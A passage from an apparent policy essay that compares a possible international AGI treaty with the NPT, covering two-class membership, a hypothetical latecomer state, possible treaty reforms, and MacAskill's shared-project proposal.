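In the earlier example of two rivals, abstaining together was worth 2 to each of them however many warheads the recognised powers had. AI could break that assumption. Suppose that each year the leaders' progress lowers the value of abstaining by g, because it strengthens their economies and armed forces, and that benefits they share with the abstainers raise it by b. After t years, abstaining together is worth

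2 − (g − b)t

If g is 0.5 and the leaders share nothing, the value falls to 1 after two years. Each rival would get the same value if both had built their own systems, so neither has much reason to abstain. If the leaders share enough that b is 0.25, the fall takes four years. Restraint lasts only if b is at least as large as g, meaning the benefits grow at least as quickly as the leaders' advantage. Article IV of the NPT never had to meet that standard, because another American or Russian warhead changed very little for most countries.

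Nobody knows the real value of g. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold chips grows about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued for five years, the usual interval between NPT review conferences, the computing power added each year would be almost 100 times as large. Followers today can download models a few months behind the best, so they do not fall behind at that pace. But a treaty that stopped the spread of advanced AI would also stop those downloads, so the better it worked, the more followers would depend on what the leaders chose to share.

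Some people want a treaty mainly because they think AGI could destroy humanity. On that view, every country gains from restraint, including those with no hope of building AGI. This argument supports a ban for all countries better than a two-class treaty, because countries in the lower class would bear the risk of mistakes made by the countries building AGI, without any control over them.

### What written classes could achieve

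Access to AI is already unequal, and a treaty might make that inequality safer and more predictable. With fewer developers at the frontier, each would have less reason to cut corners, and fewer laboratories would need protection against theft. Forethought sees this as the main advantage of a temporary monopoly, because even a few months' pause at the right moment could be valuable.

How much safer it would be to exclude some states from developing AGI depends on which states remain in the race. In one model of technology races that Hatz describes, the danger is particularly high when the competitors are closely matched. A treaty that excluded France and India but left the United States and China racing each other would remove the weaker competitors and keep the most dangerous rivalry. Dividing states into two classes would reduce that danger only if the treaty also restrained the two leaders.

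A written treaty could give other governments a promise to cite, such as a legal duty to share benefits or submit to tests. Washington's decisions about chips and models in 2025 and 2026 gave them none. The history of Article VI suggests that such a duty achieves little without a deadline and inspections. Still, other governments could more easily press a state to keep an obligation it had already accepted than to take on a new one.

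Governments outside the leading group would also know what they had to accept to join. A small country cannot plan data centres around rules as short-lived as the US system that sorted countries into three groups, which lasted four months. Fixed terms, even unequal ones, would let it decide whether the benefits were worth the restrictions.

The terms would first have to suit the United States and China, the two leaders in AI. Another study in Hatz's review argues that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in stopping the further spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and China have not publicly agreed that either would be safer if other countries stayed behind in AI.

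### Power that grows, and other objections

The most serious objection is that the classes might become permanent. Nuclear weapons gave the five nuclear-weapon states influence, but they did not make their economies grow faster, and countries such as Germany and Japan became rich without them. AGI could increase its owners' wealth, military power and scientific knowledge at the same time. By the first review conference, the lower class might have nothing left that the upper class needed.

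In 1946 the United States offered, in the Baruch Plan, to place nuclear technology under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to preserve the American lead, according to work that Hatz cites. China could see an American-led AGI treaty the same way, and India has already refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty on similar grounds.

Staying outside would also be more attractive than it was in 1968. Gomes, who advises a regional government in Brazil, argues that restricting access without providing a supervised alternative drives people towards smuggled chips, foreign suppliers and models that nobody monitors. Only 30 countries had public cloud data centres with AI chips in the 2024 survey he cites, so for many of the others a downloaded model is the most practical way to get their own AI. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the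 Mythos Debate Moot*, similarly interprets a warning from the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as an admission that hacking abilities will not stay in friendly hands.

This objection is weaker for the most advanced systems. CAISI, the US government centre that tests AI models, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, although it was probably the best open model of its time. Open releases might also become rarer, since joining the upper class of a treaty would give China a reason not to release its best models openly.

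Countries that joined would still depend on the states hosting the models. A foreign government can switch off a hosted model in a moment, even if a treaty grants a right to use it. That government would find this power useful in disputes that had nothing to do with AI.

### A country that is three months late

Suppose an AGI accord opens for signature in January 2029. It defines a "leading state" as any country where a developer trained a model with more than 10²⁷ operations before 1 January 2028. The United States and China qualify. Norland, an invented country, finishes its first such model on 3 April 2028, 93 days after the cutoff. It has a data centre with the computing power of 100,000 H100s, a company that makes an essential part for chip factories, and bad relations with one of the two leading states.

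Norland might first dispute the cutoff date. Seismographs around the world can detect a nuclear explosion, but no public instrument detects a training run. Norland could claim to have trained an earlier model in secret, and the leaders could rely only on their intelligence services to contradict it. As in 1968, the negotiators had to choose a date in the past to prevent a rush to qualify. With AI, a date only a few months ahead would be enough to start one.

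If Norland joins, it stops training large models, admits inspectors and receives hosted access to the leaders' systems. Its best engineers may move to countries where their work is still legal. Joining could make sense if the other leader promised to defend Norland, as the United States did for West Germany and Japan. Without such a promise, Norland would be in India's position in 1968, when joining meant giving up a technology that a hostile neighbour kept.

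Norland could instead **abstain** without signing the accord. It would keep its model but train no larger one, much as India held off further tests between 1974 and 1998. But Norland could not wait 24 years, because its model would be out of date within months and, if the accord's members stopped selling it chips, its data centre would be too old for frontier work within about four years.

Norland might therefore **build** its own AGI. At 40 per cent of full speed, its data centre could complete another run of 10²⁷ operations in about nine and a half months. But its rivals would have far more chips and add to them every year. Although a small, late nuclear arsenal gave India a deterrent against China, a late AGI might not deter a country with a much better one. It would still free Norland from depending on foreign models. The leading countries might respond with sanctions or sabotage.

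Norland could also threaten to publish its model's weights, and India never had a comparable threat. Developers already have commercial reasons to publish weights. The Chinese company Moonshot ran out of computing capacity for new subscribers soon after it released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Krywko (2026) explains in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets other organisations run the model on their own machines. A single release by Norland could give all the other countries in the lower class the AGI they had promised not to make.

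That threat would help Norland bargain for an exception, and so would its chip company. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and show that countries' positions in it vary widely. Swiss companies hold nine of the recorded positions, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four, while its own companies hold one. Liu and Turobov warn that having a headquarters or factory in a country doesn't prove that the government controls it. If Norland's supplier could move abroad, or its foreign owners refused to join an embargo, the government would have less to bargain with than it thought.

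The leaders would probably offer Norland something. India waited 34 years after its first test for the 2008 waiver, but it had less to offer the exporters at the start and could not make their controls pointless overnight. The leader on bad terms with Norland would then want an exception for a country friendly to it, as China sought reactors for Pakistan, and each exception would make the cut-off date harder to defend. Only countries with an essential factory or a capable laboratory could negotiate their way out of the lower class.

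### Changing the terms

Several changes would make Norland more likely to join. All of them would cost the leaders something or create a new problem.

| Change | What Norland would gain | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Entry by criteria instead of a date | A way into the upper class | Each new entrant adds a competitor |
| Duties on the leaders with deadlines | A breach it could point to | The leaders may ignore a deadline that carries no penalty |
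| Inspection of every country | Warning of what its rival is training | The leaders would have to open their most valuable laboratories |
| Benefits by right | Access that one government could not switch off | The leaders would lose a quick way to punish cheats |
| Expiry unless members renew the treaty | A vote in the future | The leaders may no longer need the other members by then |

Criteria based on capability would defeat the purpose, because they would reward Norland for building a larger model. Criteria based on conduct, such as strong security and a record of passing safety tests, would encourage better behaviour, but somebody would still have to judge the applicants. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has not decided on India's membership application in ten years.

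Inspecting every country would probably do the most to win Norland's consent. Norland mainly fears what a hostile leading country might be training, and it would learn nothing about that if inspections covered only the lower class. An American or Chinese government might object to inspection as strongly as Moscow did in the 1960s, but each would also get to see what the other was doing, which the NPT did not offer either superpower.

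Deadlines and guaranteed benefits need a means of enforcement that the leaders do not control. The treaty could automatically relax one side's duties when the other side fails to meet its own. If the leaders missed a deadline for sharing computing power, for example, the limit on other members' training could rise until the leaders complied. Placing some of the data centres in countries in the lower class would make access harder to cut off, but would also make the models in them easier to steal.

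An expiry date helps only if the leading states would lose something if the treaty lapsed. In 1995 the non-nuclear members' threat to let the NPT end was weak because they needed the treaty too. The states without AGI could improve their position by keeping some chip factories and data centres under their own control until the vote on renewal.

MacAskill's plan in Forethought replaces the two legal classes with shares in a common project. He took the idea from Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and other countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Nine founding members would develop AGI together: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy shares. A country without shares would be "in good standing" if it neither exceeded the training limit without permission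 nor attacked members, and it would receive part of the profits and access to some models. All other countries would lose AI-related trade.

Norland could enter at any time by buying shares and accepting the rules, so missing a cutoff date would not matter. If its chip company were important enough, it might have been a founder. The leaders would also give up some physical control. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder would have access to a switch that could shut them all down. If the technology allowed, each founder would hold only part of the encrypted model, so that no government could take the whole model for itself. The five nuclear-weapon states have never accepted such restraints on their arsenals.

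The votes are much less equal. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, the other eight founders 15 per cent combined, and later buyers up to 23 per cent. The United States could therefore decide ordinary questions alone. Major questions, such as releasing a model or amending the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes, which the others could not reach without the United States. They would also need the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need at least five of the other eight to agree.

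The last 10 per cent of the shares would go to all countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year, each of about 190 countries would get about $260 million, plus roughly $6 per inhabitant. India would get about $9 billion. This is a firmer promise than Article IV's "fullest possible exchange", because it sets a quantity. But a two-thirds vote would decide which countries were in good standing, so the benefit would still depend on the shareholders, above all the United States.

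MacAskill concedes that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to control by one country. The arrangement would also be temporary, with members having to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat is a somewhat encouraging precedent because its interim terms gave the American participant a majority of the votes and the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 did not. But by 1973 other countries had become important customers and partners in the satellite business. MacAskill's deadline could fall up to five years after AGI, when the United States might need its partners far less than when they joined.
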